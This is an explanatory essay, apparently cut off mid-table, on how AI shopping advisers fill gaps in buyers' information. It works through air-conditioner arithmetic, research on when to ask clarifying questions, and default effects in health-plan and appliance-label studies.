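# Do AI advisers that fill gaps in a buyer's information improve or distort the buyer's understanding?

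## What gaps does an AI adviser fill, and what counts as understanding a decision?

An AI adviser is a conversational program, built on a language model, that people ask for help with decisions. ChatGPT is the best-known example. A buyer usually types a sentence or two, such as "which of these air conditioners should I get?", and the adviser replies with a recommendation and some reasons for it. The request almost always leaves gaps, which are things the right recommendation depends on that the buyer has not stated. For example, the buyer may not have mentioned how hot the bedroom gets, what electricity costs locally, or that the lease ends next spring.

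The adviser has to deal with every gap, even if only by ignoring it, and how it does so affects both what the buyer buys and what they learn. A person can get the right air conditioner without knowing why it was right, and will then be no better prepared to choose again after a move or a change in the electricity price.

### Who takes purchase advice from chatbots

The big general-purpose chatbots now have shopping features, such as ChatGPT's Shopping Research and Perplexity Shopping. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, group both with Amazon's Rufus as programs that chat with shoppers to find out what they want, search for products and write up recommendations. Some newer programs also handle part of the purchase. Sataua (2026), in *Tech companies want AI to shop for you*, describes Meta's Muse, which prepares orders for the buyer to approve, and ChatGPT Wallet,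 which lets an agent pay. Walmart has an adviser called Sparky, and Amazon customers now use Alexa for Shopping, according to Retail Dive's *The state of holiday shopping and the consumer*. The shop partly decides which adviser a buyer can use. International Business Times' *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents* (2026) reports that Amazon blocks outside agents such as Muse, while Walmart admits approved ones within limits that the customer sets.

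It is hard to tell how many people use AI advisers to buy things. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of them use chatbots, 44% use ChatGPT and about a quarter use Gemini, Google's chatbot. But Pew's breakdown by purpose, in *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, has no category for shopping. The closest is searching for information, at 42%.

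The most direct figure from a general poll dates from July 2025, when AP-NORC, a polling partnership of the Associated Press, surveyed 1,437 US adults and 26% reported using AI for shopping, according to *So far, only one-third of Americans have ever used AI for work*. ChatGPT's reach among US adults has grown by about ten percentage points since 2025, so the share is probably higher today.

Most of the recent figures concern plans for holiday shopping, and they contradict each other. The National Retail Federation, the US retailers' trade body, found in November 2026 that 49% of holiday shoppers plan to use AI. The share ranges from 68% of Generation Z to 23% of baby boomers, according to *Half of holiday shoppers plan to use AI this season* (Zeller, 2026). In a Bank of America survey reported by Sataua, 72% of Americans do not plan to use AI for holiday shopping, up from 49% a year earlier,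 and only 17% plan to use it to compare prices or deals. The bank asked the question the same way in both years, so wording cannot explain the increase, though the bank has no data on what people then do. Wording might explain some of the difference between the two surveys, since the federation counted any use of AI "to support" the shopping.

Companies that sell services to retailers tend to publish higher figures. The marketing firm Attentive surveyed 600 US consumers and found that 67% had used AI tools to manage purchases in the previous three months, Retail Dive reports. In a July 2026 survey of 2,338 US adults by Semrush and Exploding Topics, 57.5% of those who use AI at least occasionally had bought something on a chatbot's recommendation, and the same share had decided against buying something. In *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, a study of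 recorded chats, Tannenbaum (2026) cites these numbers and cautions against reading them as rates per conversation. For example, if each conversation independently had a 5% chance of leading to a purchase, a person who had held 17 conversations would have a 58% chance of having made at least one purchase.

At least a quarter of US adults probably take some purchase advice from AI. Whether the figure is closer to a third or a half depends mostly on what counts as advice.

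### Two air conditioners

Suppose a buyer is choosing between two air conditioners, A and B, that cool a room equally well and last ten years. A costs $300 and draws 1.0 kilowatt, while B costs $450 and draws 0.75 kilowatts. For simplicity, future savings are not discounted, so a dollar saved in year ten counts as much as a dollar today.

B uses 0.25 kilowatt-hours less for every hour it runs. If it runs *h* hours a year and electricity costs *p* dollars per kilowatt-hour, B saves 2.5 × *h* × *p* dollars over ten years, but it costs $150 more to buy.

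| Hours a year | Price per kWh | Ten-year cost of A | Ten-year cost of B | Cheaper overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | $0.16 | $1,500 | $1,350 | B, by $150 |
| 375 | $0.16 | $900 | $900 | Neither |
| 200 | $0.12 | $540 | $630 | A, by $90 |

The middle row gives the break-even value, the value of an input at which the better option changes. When electricity costs $0.16, it is 375 hours of use a year, or roughly six hours a day for two months. At $0.12 it rises to 500 hours, because B takes more use to pay for itself when electricity is cheaper.

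Suppose two buyers, Maria and Tom, will each run the unit for 750 hours a year and pay $0.16 per kWh for electricity. The adviser tells Maria only that B is cheaper. It tells Tom that B is cheaper if he runs it for more than about 375 hours a year at his electricity price, that A is cheaper below that, and that the threshold would be higher if electricity were cheaper. Both buy B and save $150. Later, each is asked for advice by a sister in a cooler town who would run the unit for 200 hours a year at $0.12 per kWh. Maria recommends B, which costs her sister $90 more than A would. Tom knows that the answer depends on use, so he first asks his sister how often she would run it.

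### Four kinds of gap

Some gaps concern facts about the buyer's circumstances, such as the hours of use, the electricity price, the size of the window, and whether the landlord pays the bill. Each has a true answer that the buyer either knows or could find out, perhaps with some effort. For example, few people know offhand how many hours a year they run their air conditioner.

Preferences are different because the buyer can't look them up on a bill or measure them with a tape. They include how much a quieter bedroom is worth to the buyer, and whether the buyer would rather keep $150 now than save $300 over ten years. A preference can also be a hard constraint, a requirement that any acceptable option must meet. A buyer who will not spend more than $400 rules out B, however much it would save over ten years.

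Other gaps are facts about the product, such as whether B really draws 0.75 kilowatts in use or how often its compressor fails. The buyer can't be expected to know these, so the adviser has to look them up. If it can't find them, any figure it gives is as much a guess as its figure for the hours.

The last kind consists of considerations the buyer has never heard of. Saracay and colleagues describe someone shopping for hiking boots who states a size, a price and a colour, without knowing that the depth of the lugs (the studs on the sole) affects which terrain is safe to walk on. That buyer cannot answer a question about lug depth and would not think to raise it. In the air-conditioner case, such a buyer would compare the two price tags without ever having thought about power draw.

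The same product feature can be a different kind of gap for different people. Saracay and colleagues asked 25 participants about ten features of a sweater, and let them either state a preference or first request examples or an explanation. Every participant needed help with at least one feature, and gender was the only feature they all handled in the same way. This small study suggests that an adviser cannot tell from the product alone which questions a given buyer can answer.

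### What the adviser can do about a gap

A buyer writes: "A or B? It's for my bedroom." The adviser has four possible moves.

An AI adviser can fill a gap by asking the buyer a clarifying question before answering, such as "Roughly how many hours a year will you run it, and what do you pay per kilowatt-hour?" This takes the buyer some effort, and the reply may be a guess.

The adviser can infer the answer from the conversation or its memory of earlier ones. If the buyer once mentioned living in Phoenix, it might reply, "Phoenix summers are long, so you'll run it a lot. Get B." That is sensible unless the buyer has since moved or the bedroom is in a mountain holiday cabin.

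An AI adviser can use a default, which is a value or option that applies unless the buyer changes it. For example, it might say, "Assuming 750 hours a year at $0.16, B works out $150 cheaper over ten years. Tell me if your numbers are different."

The adviser can also say something accurate that leaves out running costs, such as "Get A. It cools just as well and costs $150 less."

An adviser can state an inference or a default openly or leave it hidden, and this may affect the buyer's understanding more than whether the adviser used an inference or a default. If the adviser had worked with 750 hours and written only "B is cheaper", the 750 would be a silent assumption, meaning a value the adviser uses to fill a gap without telling the buyer. The reply recommending A contains a silent omission, which is information that could change the decision, left out with no sign that it is missing. Many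 omissions are harmless, such as the colour of the power cord, and buyers would not read an answer that covered everything.

Walmart's Sparky shows how ordinary this kind of gap-filling has become. Rijo (2026), in *Walmart's AI agent Sparky turns photos of handwritten lists into carts*, describes how it turns a photo of a handwritten shopping list into a filled cart and picks a brand wherever the list names none. The shopper can see which brand Sparky picked, but it is harder to see why, and Rijo raises the question of how brands get into Sparky's picks.

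### Choice quality, satisfaction and comprehension

An adviser might improve at least three things. Choice quality is how well the chosen option suits the buyer's own circumstances and aims. Satisfaction is how pleased the buyer is with the advice or the purchase. Comprehension is the buyer's tested ability to say what the recommendation depends on and how it would change if the facts changed. People who feel well informed may not be, so a researcher has to test them by presenting changed facts and seeing how they answer.

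It is tempting to treat the three as one, on the theory that a buyer who understands more will choose better and be happier about it. Often that is true. But each can go up while another goes down:

- A buyer used to do such sums on paper, slipped a decimal and bought A. This time an adviser says "B is cheaper", silently assuming 750 hours, and 750 happens to be right. The choice is $150 better. The buyer, who once knew that hours of use came into it, no longer thinks about them.
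- A buyer who will run the unit for 200 hours at $0.12 gets a quick, friendly, confident recommendation of B and is delighted. The choice is $90 worse. The buyer will probably never find out, because nobody receives an electricity bill for the air conditioner they didn't buy.
- An adviser asks about hours and price, explains the break-even value, and leaves the buyer aware that the answer turns on how hot the next ten summers are. The buyer understands the decision much better and likes the experience less, having hoped for a one-word answer.
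- A buyer learns that the threshold is 375 hours, expects to use 300, and buys A. The summers turn out hot and actual use is 750 hours. Following a bare "get B" would have saved $150.

The last case is bad luck, and it isn't a reason to avoid explaining things. But it means an experimenter cannot infer how well a buyer understood a decision from how good the choice was, or how good the choice was from how well the buyer understood it. Sales figures and star ratings don't measure either one. The 57.5% who have bought something on a chatbot's recommendation could include any mixture of these four buyers.

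### Why people expect opposite results

Filling gaps could help because many buyers would otherwise compare only the purchase prices, $300 and $450. An adviser that brings in running costs shows them that there is also a yearly cost, which depends on hours of use and the electricity price. It then does the multiplication, which people get wrong or skip. Even a crude default can teach something if the buyer can see it. Someone who reads "assuming 750 hours a year" and thinks "that's far too many" has learned that hours of use matter to the decision.

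Those who expect distortion argue that the same fluent answer hides its assumptions. When a recommendation reads as complete, the buyer has no sign that somebody had to pick a number, or that the number describes the buyer's own life and the buyer is the best person to correct it. They also expect buyers to check less, since a finished answer removes the main reason to look at the electricity bill. The result would be overreliance, which means accepting advice that is wrong or unsuitable. Buyers have good reason to keep checking, because AI agents that Visa sent shopping for televisions and laptops failed nearly half the time, according to Roberts (2026) in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*.

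Buyers do not seem especially credulous so far. Most still verify AI recommendations before buying, especially for costly or health-related purchases, according to *AI shopping assistants growing in popularity, but consumer trust still lags* (Hanford-Ostmann and Liebergen, 2026). Consumers also turn down about six in ten of the products that AI shopping assistants suggest, according to *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (Broderick, 2026). This is only partly reassuring, because checking a product's details won't reveal the adviser's mistakes about the buyer. A careful buyer could confirm B's price, reviews and power draw and still not discover that the adviser had assumed 750 hours.

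Both camps accept that the arithmetic is useful. They disagree about whether buyers notice an assumption when the adviser states it, and about how much thinking those buyers would have done alone. Those who worry about distortion sometimes overestimate how much thinking that would be. A person who buys on the price tag is in effect assuming that electricity is free. If that person will run the unit for 600 hours a year at $0.16 per kilowatt-hour, an adviser's rough guess of 750 hours still leads to the machine that is cheaper overall, including electricity.

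## When should the adviser ask, and when should it assume?

Decision theorists define the value of information as the expected improvement in a decision's outcome from learning an answer before acting. An adviser that could estimate this value would ask a question only when the answer was worth the buyer's trouble, and would otherwise make an assumption.

### What a question is worth

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, write the value of a question like this:

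V(*a* | *h*) = E[ max E[U(*y*) | *h*, *a*, *o*] ] − max E[U(*y*) | *h*]

Here *h* is the conversation so far (not hours of use), *a* is a question the adviser might ask, and *o* is the buyer's answer. The outcome *y* is what the adviser delivers, in our case a recommendation of air conditioner A or B, and U(*y*) is how good that outcome is for this buyer. E is an average weighted by probability, and "max" means the adviser picks the *y* with the highest average.

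The part after the minus sign is therefore the value of the best recommendation the adviser can make with what it already knows. The part before it is the average value of the best recommendation for each possible answer, weighted by how likely that answer is.

Suppose 70% of the people who ask about A and B are heavy users like Maria and Tom, for whom B is $150 cheaper over ten years. The other 30% are light users like the two sisters, for whom A is $90 cheaper. The table shows how much buyers save under each policy compared with buying A.

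| What the adviser does | Heavy users (70%) | Light users (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends A to everyone | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Recommends B to everyone | $150 | −$90 | $78 |
| Asks about use, then recommends the cheaper unit | $150 | $0 | $105 |

If the adviser doesn't ask, its best option is to recommend B to everyone, which is worth $78 on average. Asking first raises the average to $105, a gain of $27, not counting the effort of answering. The gain comes entirely from light users, who avoid a $90 mistake. Heavy users would have got B anyway, so answering only takes up their time.

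A question is worth asking only if the answer could change the adviser's recommendation. Suppose even the lightest users ran the unit for 400 hours a year at $0.16 per kilowatt-hour. B would still be $10 cheaper for them, so the adviser would recommend B whatever the buyer said. The answer could change the buyer's saving from $150 to $10, but not the recommendation. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) sets out the general result, which dates from the 1960s. Leaving aside the burden of asking, an answer can never have negative value, because the adviser could always ignore it, and it has no value if the adviser would do the same thing regardless.

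The value of asking depends on more than how uncertain the adviser is about a buyer's type. The question is worth the most, about $56, when 37.5% of buyers are heavy users, because A and B are then equally good on average and the adviser has no good default recommendation. It is worth less, $45, when half of buyers are heavy users, even though the adviser is then most uncertain about the buyer's type. If 95% are heavy users, the question is worth only $4.50.

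An adviser that asks questions until it feels certain will therefore ask too many. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this on ambiguous factual questions, with a language model playing the user. With a small Llama model, the program that estimated the value of each clarifying question reached its best score, 0.55 out of 1, after an average of 5.6 questions. A version that tried to reduce its own uncertainty asked up to nine and never scored above 0.54. The scores are nearly the same, so the benefit is mostly that the user has fewer questions to answer.

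### What it costs to answer

The formula has no term for the buyer's effort. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, subtract a fixed amount for each question, and their program asks only if the result is positive. For the air conditioners, the adviser should ask if the average buyer would pay less than $27 to avoid the time and bother of answering. Most people would pay less than that to avoid one question about summer use, though they might pay more to avoid a ninth question.

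Whether it is better to ask can depend on how much each question burdens the shopper. Dong and colleagues took a simulated online shop and deleted details from the shopping requests, so that "buy a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium" became "buy a t-shirt". A program using a 2025 OpenAI model scored 0.54 out of 1 for how well its purchase matched what the user wanted when it asked nothing, and 0.63 when it asked roughly three questions. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, asking still scores higher, at 0.60. With a penalty of 0.05, not asking beats every method they tried, including their own, which still asked too many questions. Nobody measured how much a question burdens a shopper, and the researchers subtracted the same amount for each question because it was simple.

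Higher stakes justify more questions. Dong and colleagues compared an animal-guessing game, where a correct answer earned 1 point, with a medical diagnosis worth 10 points, with the same penalty per question. In one example of the game, their program stopped after eight questions and guessed correctly, although it was only 55% confident. In the diagnosis example, a rival program that stopped at 90% confidence answered wrongly after nine questions, while theirs continued to the thirteenth and answered correctly. By the same reasoning, an adviser should accept far more doubt about a $15 phone charger than about a $30,000 car.

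The best evidence on how many questions people will tolerate is older and comes from paid volunteers. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020) showed people a product from Amazon, took it off the screen, and had them find it again by answering "yes", "no" or "not sure" to a program's questions. When the program silently replaced wrong answers with right ones, people answered 11.4 questions per product on average, and 14% said they stopped because they were tired. When it used their real answers, they answered 21 on average, and 34% said they stopped for that reason. In a similar study, *Learning to Ask* (2024), 26 crowd workers answered about nine questions per product but said they were willing to answer about six. Ordinary shoppers aren't paid to answer, so they would probably tolerate fewer questions.

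Wrong answers also reduce what a question is worth. They made up 12% to 17% of answers in the experiments by Zou and colleagues, and 12% in *Learning to Ask*. Some of the questions were vague, and the participants were recalling an assigned product instead of describing their own lives, so the rate for air conditioners could be higher or lower. If 12% of buyers tell the adviser the wrong type, some heavy users end up with A, some light users end up with B, and the value of asking falls from $27 to about $11. At 17% it is less than $5. Once more than about a fifth of answers are wrong, the adviser does better to ignore them and recommend B to everyone.

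### Cheaper ways to find out

The adviser can also act on a guess and let the buyer correct it. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let their simulated users reject a wrong answer and explain what was wrong with it, the program got about the same score with a total of 3.6 questions and corrections instead of 5.6 questions.

In the air-conditioner case, this would mean recommending B "assuming you run it about 750 hours a year". If two-thirds of the light users notice that the figure is too high and object, the policy is worth $96 on average. Asking everyone is then worth only $9 more. If objecting costs nothing, asking is worthwhile only when answering costs the average buyer less than $9. The simulated users always knew what they had meant and could tell when the program had misunderstood, but a real buyer can tell only if the adviser states the assumption.

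The adviser can also give a conditional answer like the one Tom got, which recommends B above 375 hours a year and A below. A buyer who knows their own hours can then choose the right unit without a follow-up question.

Covering every possible case instead of asking can make an answer too long. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who asks whether an outfit suits tonight's event. A chatbot that covers every case has to go through dress codes, fabrics and colours, when it could have asked what the user is wearing and what the dress code is. A conditional answer is short when only one number is unknown, but five gaps with two possible values each would make 32 cases, and a question would then be easier on the buyer.

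### Guessing what most people want

Buyers' answers tend to be correlated, so one answer can help the adviser guess others. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) models this with two clusters of users who each have *n* yes-or-no preferences. Users in one cluster start with "no" on everything, and users in the other start with "yes". Each preference then flips independently with a probability below one half, called noise. The paper's example is a holiday planner whose customers mostly want either cheap activities or expensive ones, though a thrifty traveller may splurge on one dinner.

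The adviser knows how common each cluster is and how much noise there is, but not which cluster this user belongs to. It asks about *k* of the *n* preferences and guesses the others. The user's utility is *n* − *k* − B, where B is the number of wrong guesses (not the air conditioner). Each question lowers utility by one point, as does each wrong guess. Asking about a preference gains nothing on that preference itself, because the question takes away the point earned for getting it right. A question helps only through what it reveals about the preferences the adviser didn't ask about.

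The adviser gets the highest average utility by working out which cluster the user more probably belongs to and filling in every remaining preference with that cluster's usual answer. With equal clusters, this means copying the answer the user has given more often. With ten preferences, equal clusters and 10% noise, an adviser that asks no questions gets half of its guesses right, for a utility of 5. After one question, it is 90% confident of the user's cluster and gets 82% of the other nine right, for a utility of about 7.4. A second question lowers the average to about 6.6, because it leaves one fewer preference to guess without making the guesses more accurate.

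The adviser should ask nothing in two situations. The first is when people's preferences are so individual that the adviser can infer little from one about the others. If noise in this example is 40%, one question lowers the average only from 5 to about 4.7. The second is when one cluster is so large that the adviser will usually be right without asking.

Suppose 90% of users belong to one cluster, with ten preferences and 10% noise as before. Guessing the majority's answers without asking anything gives an average utility of 8.2, and asking one question lowers it to about 7.4. So an adviser that maximizes average utility will not ask. But the 8.2 averages a utility of 9 for typical users and 1 for everyone else. If the adviser asked one question and followed the answer, both groups would get about 7.4, a loss of about 1.6 for typical users and a gain of about 6.4 for the others.

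The same thing happens to the light users in the air-conditioner example. Recommending B to everyone looks good on average, at $78, but each light user loses $90. If light users were only 5% of buyers, asking about usage would be worth only $4.50 per buyer on average. An adviser might reasonably skip the question, but each light user would still lose $90. They are also the least likely to be warned by a friend, since most of their friends will have been happy with B.

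Park and colleagues replace the plain average with a measure of welfare that gives more weight to people who are badly served. The weight is set by a number γ, which runs from 0, the plain average, to infinity, where only the worst-off user counts. When noise is low, raising γ at first increases the best number of questions, because more questions help the adviser recognise users it would otherwise misjudge. As γ rises further, the best number falls, eventually to zero, because every question is a burden on all users, and someone whose answers look like the other cluster's will be badly served however many the adviser asks. If it asks about all *n* preferences, every user's welfare is exactly zero. The model therefore supports asking more questions out of moderate concern for atypical buyers, but not asking without limit.

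They also tested the idea on real preferences, using 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They counted each person's top two as liked and the other eight as not liked. A program then tried to recover all ten answers by asking about some and guessing the rest, with each question counted as 0.3 of a wrong guess. When results were scored by the plain average, asking four questions was best. The best number rose to nine with γ at 5, and to all ten with γ at 10.

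The rise from four to nine fits the theory, but I would not put much weight on the ten.

Every person in the data likes exactly two kinds, so a program that asked nothing and guessed "not liked" ten times would make two mistakes per person and give everyone a utility of 8. Asking all ten questions loses 3 points and gives everyone 7. Under this scoring, nobody should prefer asking all ten questions, however much they care about equality.

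### Training a model to ask better questions

A real adviser rarely knows that 70% of its buyers are heavy users, or how much each mistake would harm them. Pranav M R and colleagues trained a language model to ask useful questions without giving it these figures. The model's task was generating images rather than advising buyers, which let them start from requests whose missing details they knew exactly.

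The researchers used a language model to split long written descriptions of photographs into at least 20 details each. They hid between one and 15 of these details and had a model rewrite the rest as a short request. One request described a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a pole but left out the black horse and buggy painted on it. The assistant, a small open model called Qwen3-8B, then questioned a simulated user who had the full description and answered only what it asked. After the questions, the assistant wrote its own description of the picture. Its reward was the share of hidden details that another model found in this description. The assistant made 32 attempts at each request, and training reinforced the attempts that recovered more hidden details than average.

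In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had earlier rewarded any question whose answer drew on hidden information. Rewarding the final description is closer to the value-of-information formula, because a question is rewarded only if its answer improves the result. But this method still falls well short of the formula, because it counted every hidden detail equally in training. An air-conditioner adviser trained this way would get as much credit for learning the buyer's favourite colour as for learning the hours of use.

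With simulated users who answered every question, training raised the share of hidden details recovered from 28% to 78%, with the same number of questions. When neither version could ask anything, the trained version did no better than the original (14% against 15%), so the improvement came from its questions and not from better guessing. When the trained version could decide how many questions to ask, it asked too few and recovered less than when the researchers fixed the number.

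The researchers then ran a preregistered study, publishing their plan before they collected the data. Each of the 76 participants did three sessions with the original model and three with the trained one, for a total of 456 sessions. In each session, the participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked.

| Average per session | Original model | Trained model |
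|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

With the trained model, people answered about two fewer questions, finished a minute and a half sooner, and got images closer to the photograph. The gain in similarity was small on a scale with a maximum of 1, but nearly twice the original model's. The trained model's questions were about 21 words longer and drew longer answers, so counting questions would overstate how much effort it saved. The researchers did not measure how demanding people found it.

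The biggest obstacle to applying this to shopping is that participants could look at the photograph throughout, so they could answer any question about it by checking. A buyer has no such picture of the right air conditioner and may not be able to answer the adviser's question.

### What the buyer learns earns no credit

In the formula from Pranav M R and colleagues, U depends only on *y*, what the adviser delivers. In the model from Park and colleagues, utility depends on the number of questions and the number of wrong guesses. Both measure how well the output fits the buyer's preferences, with a penalty for asking questions in Park's model, but neither measures what the buyer learns. Maria and Tom would get the same score because both bought B and saved $150, though only Tom could advise his sister.

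This can change which questions seem worth asking. When even light users would save $10 with B, the formula assigns no value to asking about hours of use. But a buyer might still learn from the question that the saving depends on use, and remember that when buying a heater.

The calculation could also include the value of what the buyer learns from being asked. Suppose a buyer has a one-in-three chance of facing a similar choice later, and would lose $90 on it without knowing that hours of use matter. Learning this is then worth $30, slightly more than the $27 the question is worth for the current purchase. These numbers are invented, but they show that leaving out learning can substantially understate a question's value.

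A question also doesn't always improve the buyer's understanding. A buyer who types "about 750" and gets back "B" learns that the adviser wanted a number, but not how it used the number or what number would have changed the answer. Questions may even make buyers less careful. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that people spent less time reviewing answers that followed clarifying questions.

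Pranav M R and colleagues argue that good clarification should make people's knowledge and judgment more valuable in the long run, and suggest that questions could draw attention to things a user has overlooked. Their study did not test whether participants learned anything. Training an adviser only on the quality of its output does not reward it for asking a question that teaches the user rather than one that merely collects a number.

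## When does a default help a buyer, and when does it mislead?

An adviser that decides not to ask about a gap has to put something in it, and the usual filler is a default.

A default input is a value an adviser assumes in a calculation, such as 750 hours of air conditioner use a year. A default option is a choice that takes effect unless the buyer picks another, such as an insurance plan already ticked on a form.

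A buyer who is shown a default option can see that there was a choice and usually what the alternatives were. A default input is harder to spot because the adviser has already used it to rank the alternatives by the time the buyer reads the answer. Buyers can reject a preselected plan simply because they dislike it, but to reject a default input they have to notice it, know the right figure, and find out whether the difference matters.

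A preselected option can also hide an assumption about the buyer. A website that preselects the cheapest health plan for a family must first ask or assume how often the family sees a doctor. If it assumes the wrong number of visits, it will still use that number for its next recommendation, even if the family switches to another plan.

### Why people keep defaults

Most experiments on defaults concern default options. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Each set compared people who had to opt in to something with people who got it unless they opted out. In yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised the share who ended up with it by 27 percentage points on average. The effect was clearly positive in 46 of the 58 sets, unclear in ten and negative in two. Its size varied a great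 deal and tended to be larger when people were buying something.

Researchers usually give three reasons why defaults stick. The most obvious is effort, since accepting a default saves people from filling in a form or working out what they want. The evidence for this is weaker than one might expect. *The Limits of Defaults* reports experiments in which defaults had a larger effect when people had to decide quickly, and little or none when they had longer. That fits the effort explanation, but people in a hurry may also rely more on anything that looks like advice. Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how strongly each study's design involved each explanation, and ease made no measurable difference. They caution that few of the studies varied how hard it was to opt out, although governments do vary this. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking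 a box and later required a notarised statement.

People also read defaults as recommendations. In *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006) found that people take defaults for organ donation and retirement saving as a sign of what the policymakers who set them favour. A preregistered replication of three of their studies with 602 Americans, *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options*, got the same results. This probably matters even more with an AI adviser, because the buyer came for a recommendation. The buyer may take "assuming 750 hours a year" as an expert's estimate of their own habits when it is only a convenient number or, if a shop runs the adviser, a number that suits the shop.

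The remaining explanation is that people use the default as their point of comparison and judge the alternatives by what they would gain or lose by leaving it. Dinner, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Partitioning Default Effects*, asked 190 people to imagine that a contractor had renovated their home, fitted one kind of light bulb, and offered to swap it for another kind at no charge. When the contractor had fitted cheap, inefficient incandescent bulbs, 43.8% of people kept them, but only 20.2% chose incandescent when the fitted bulbs were efficient fluorescent ones.

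Before choosing, participants wrote down their thoughts about the decision. They tended to list more thoughts in favour of the bulb already in place, and to list them earlier, and this difference statistically accounted for the default's effect on choice. People who said they had taken the easy option, or had done what the contractor seemed to want, were no more likely than others to have kept the default. That is weak evidence against the other two explanations, because people often don't know why they chose something. But the results suggest that a default can change which reasons come to mind, not only whether people bother to think of any. A default input might have a similar effect, since a buyer who sees 750 hours may start from that number and adjust too little.

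### Choosing a health plan

None of this makes defaults bad for buyers. If people choose badly when left alone, a good default could help them a lot, and the best demonstration comes from health insurance. Johnson, Hassin and colleagues (2013), in *Can Consumers Make Affordable Care Affordable?*, ran six online experiments modelled on the insurance marketplaces that the United States was then opening. Participants imagined buying a plan for a family of three. The researchers told them how many times the family would see a doctor that year and what its other medical bills would come to, so nobody had to predict anything. The task was to find the cheapest plan, whose cost for the year is:

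12 × monthly premium + number of visits × fee per visit + the smaller of the other bills and the deductible

The deductible is the amount the family pays towards those other bills before the insurer starts paying. The two invented plans below show why the calculation is easy to get wrong.

| | Low-deductible plan | High-deductible plan |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly premium | $420 | $340 |
| Fee per visit | $10 | $30 |
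| Deductible | $250 | $1,000 |
| Cost with 9 visits and $900 of other bills | $5,380 | $5,250 |
| Cost with 20 visits and $1,500 of other bills | $5,490 | $5,680 |

The family with nine visits saves a net $130 by accepting a $1,000 deductible instead of a $250 one, even though the larger deductible looks alarming, because the lower premium saves $960 over the year.

In the first experiment, people found the cheapest plan 42% of the time when choosing from four, and their average mistake cost over $200. With eight plans, they found it 21% of the time, not reliably better than picking at random. All of them had passed a test on what premiums, fees and deductibles are.

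The second experiment paid people for the right answer, with an extra dollar and a ticket in a $200 lottery. They did no better.

In the third and fourth experiments, some participants got a calculator that showed each plan's total cost for the year. Without it, people in the third experiment chose correctly 32% of the time and lost $611 on average. The calculator made a difference only in the fourth, where it cut the average mistake by $216, to $364. Even then, people chose correctly only 47% of the time. They seem to have given a dollar of deductibles or other out-of-pocket costs more weight than a dollar of premium. The calculator reduced this bias but didn't remove it.

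In the fifth experiment, the researchers gave the task to business students at Columbia University taking a course on consumer finance. The students were right 73% of the time and lost $126 on average. The 40% who reported using a spreadsheet were right 85% of the time and lost $47 on average.

The sixth experiment tested ways to bring ordinary buyers up to that level. Everyone first took a tutorial on working out the yearly cost and had to answer a quiz question correctly. People who got only the tutorial chose about as badly as those in the earlier experiments, with an average mistake of $533. Another group also lost ten cents for every $100 they overspent. They took 38% longer but did not choose significantly better.

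A calculator that came with an explanation of how it worked improved choices. A "smart default", which preselected the cheapest plan for the family's stated use, also improved them. With both, the average mistake fell to $77, and people did about as well as the business students.

About 21% of people actively picked a plan other than the default, and the researchers take this as a sign that the others were not accepting it mindlessly. However, the default was always the cheapest plan, so by the experiment's standard everyone who rejected it made a mistake. Their choices show that people felt free to reject the default, but not that they understood it.

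People also could not tell how well they were doing. In the third, fourth and sixth experiments they rated their confidence from 1 to 9, and those without help averaged between 6.6 and 7.6. The correlation between confidence and choosing the cheapest plan was .09, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Paying people raised their confidence but not their accuracy, and the smart default improved accuracy without making people noticeably more confident. An adviser that waits for buyers to say they are unsure will therefore miss most of those who need help.

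These experiments are strong evidence that a well-fitted default improves people's choices, but they do not test whether anyone understood the decision better afterwards. Participants took the comprehension test and the quiz before choosing, and they did not have to say afterwards which plan would be cheapest if the family saw the doctor 20 times. In the invented table above, that family should take the low-deductible plan, but a buyer who had merely accepted the default for nine visits would have no way to know that.

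The researchers also supplied the number of visits, so the smart default could not be based on a wrong guess. Real buyers have to estimate that number or let the adviser do it. If the adviser wrongly assumes nine visits and $900 of other bills for the family in the bottom row, its default costs them $190 more than the plan it steered them away from, even though its calculation is correct.

### Labels that assume an average household

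Federal law requires American appliances to carry a yellow EnergyGuide label estimating their yearly running cost. The estimate uses national figures as default inputs, though running costs differ widely. According to Davis and Metcalf (2014), in *Does Better Information Lead to Better Choices?*, a typical room air conditioner cost $28 a year to run in Washington state and $316 in Florida, because Floridians need far more hours of cooling and pay more for electricity. The label's estimate was based on 750 hours of use a year, an old industry rule of thumb. The national average was 1,265 hours in the government data that Davis and Metcalf used.

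Their experiment, published in 2016, tested labels tailored to the buyer's state. They asked 2,440 adults from a nationally representative panel to make three imaginary purchases, each time choosing among three room air conditioners that differed only in price and running cost. In one set, the prices were $200, $420 and $550, and the more expensive models used less electricity. Half the participants saw labels with national averages (using the 1,265 hours), and half saw labels with the average electricity price and hours of use in their own state.

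Davis and Metcalf then calculated what each chosen model would cost over 12 years in the participant's state, giving future savings less weight than present ones. The table shows how much the state labels changed the average purchase price and this lifetime cost.

| States, by running cost | Change in purchase price | Change in lifetime cost |
|---|---|---|
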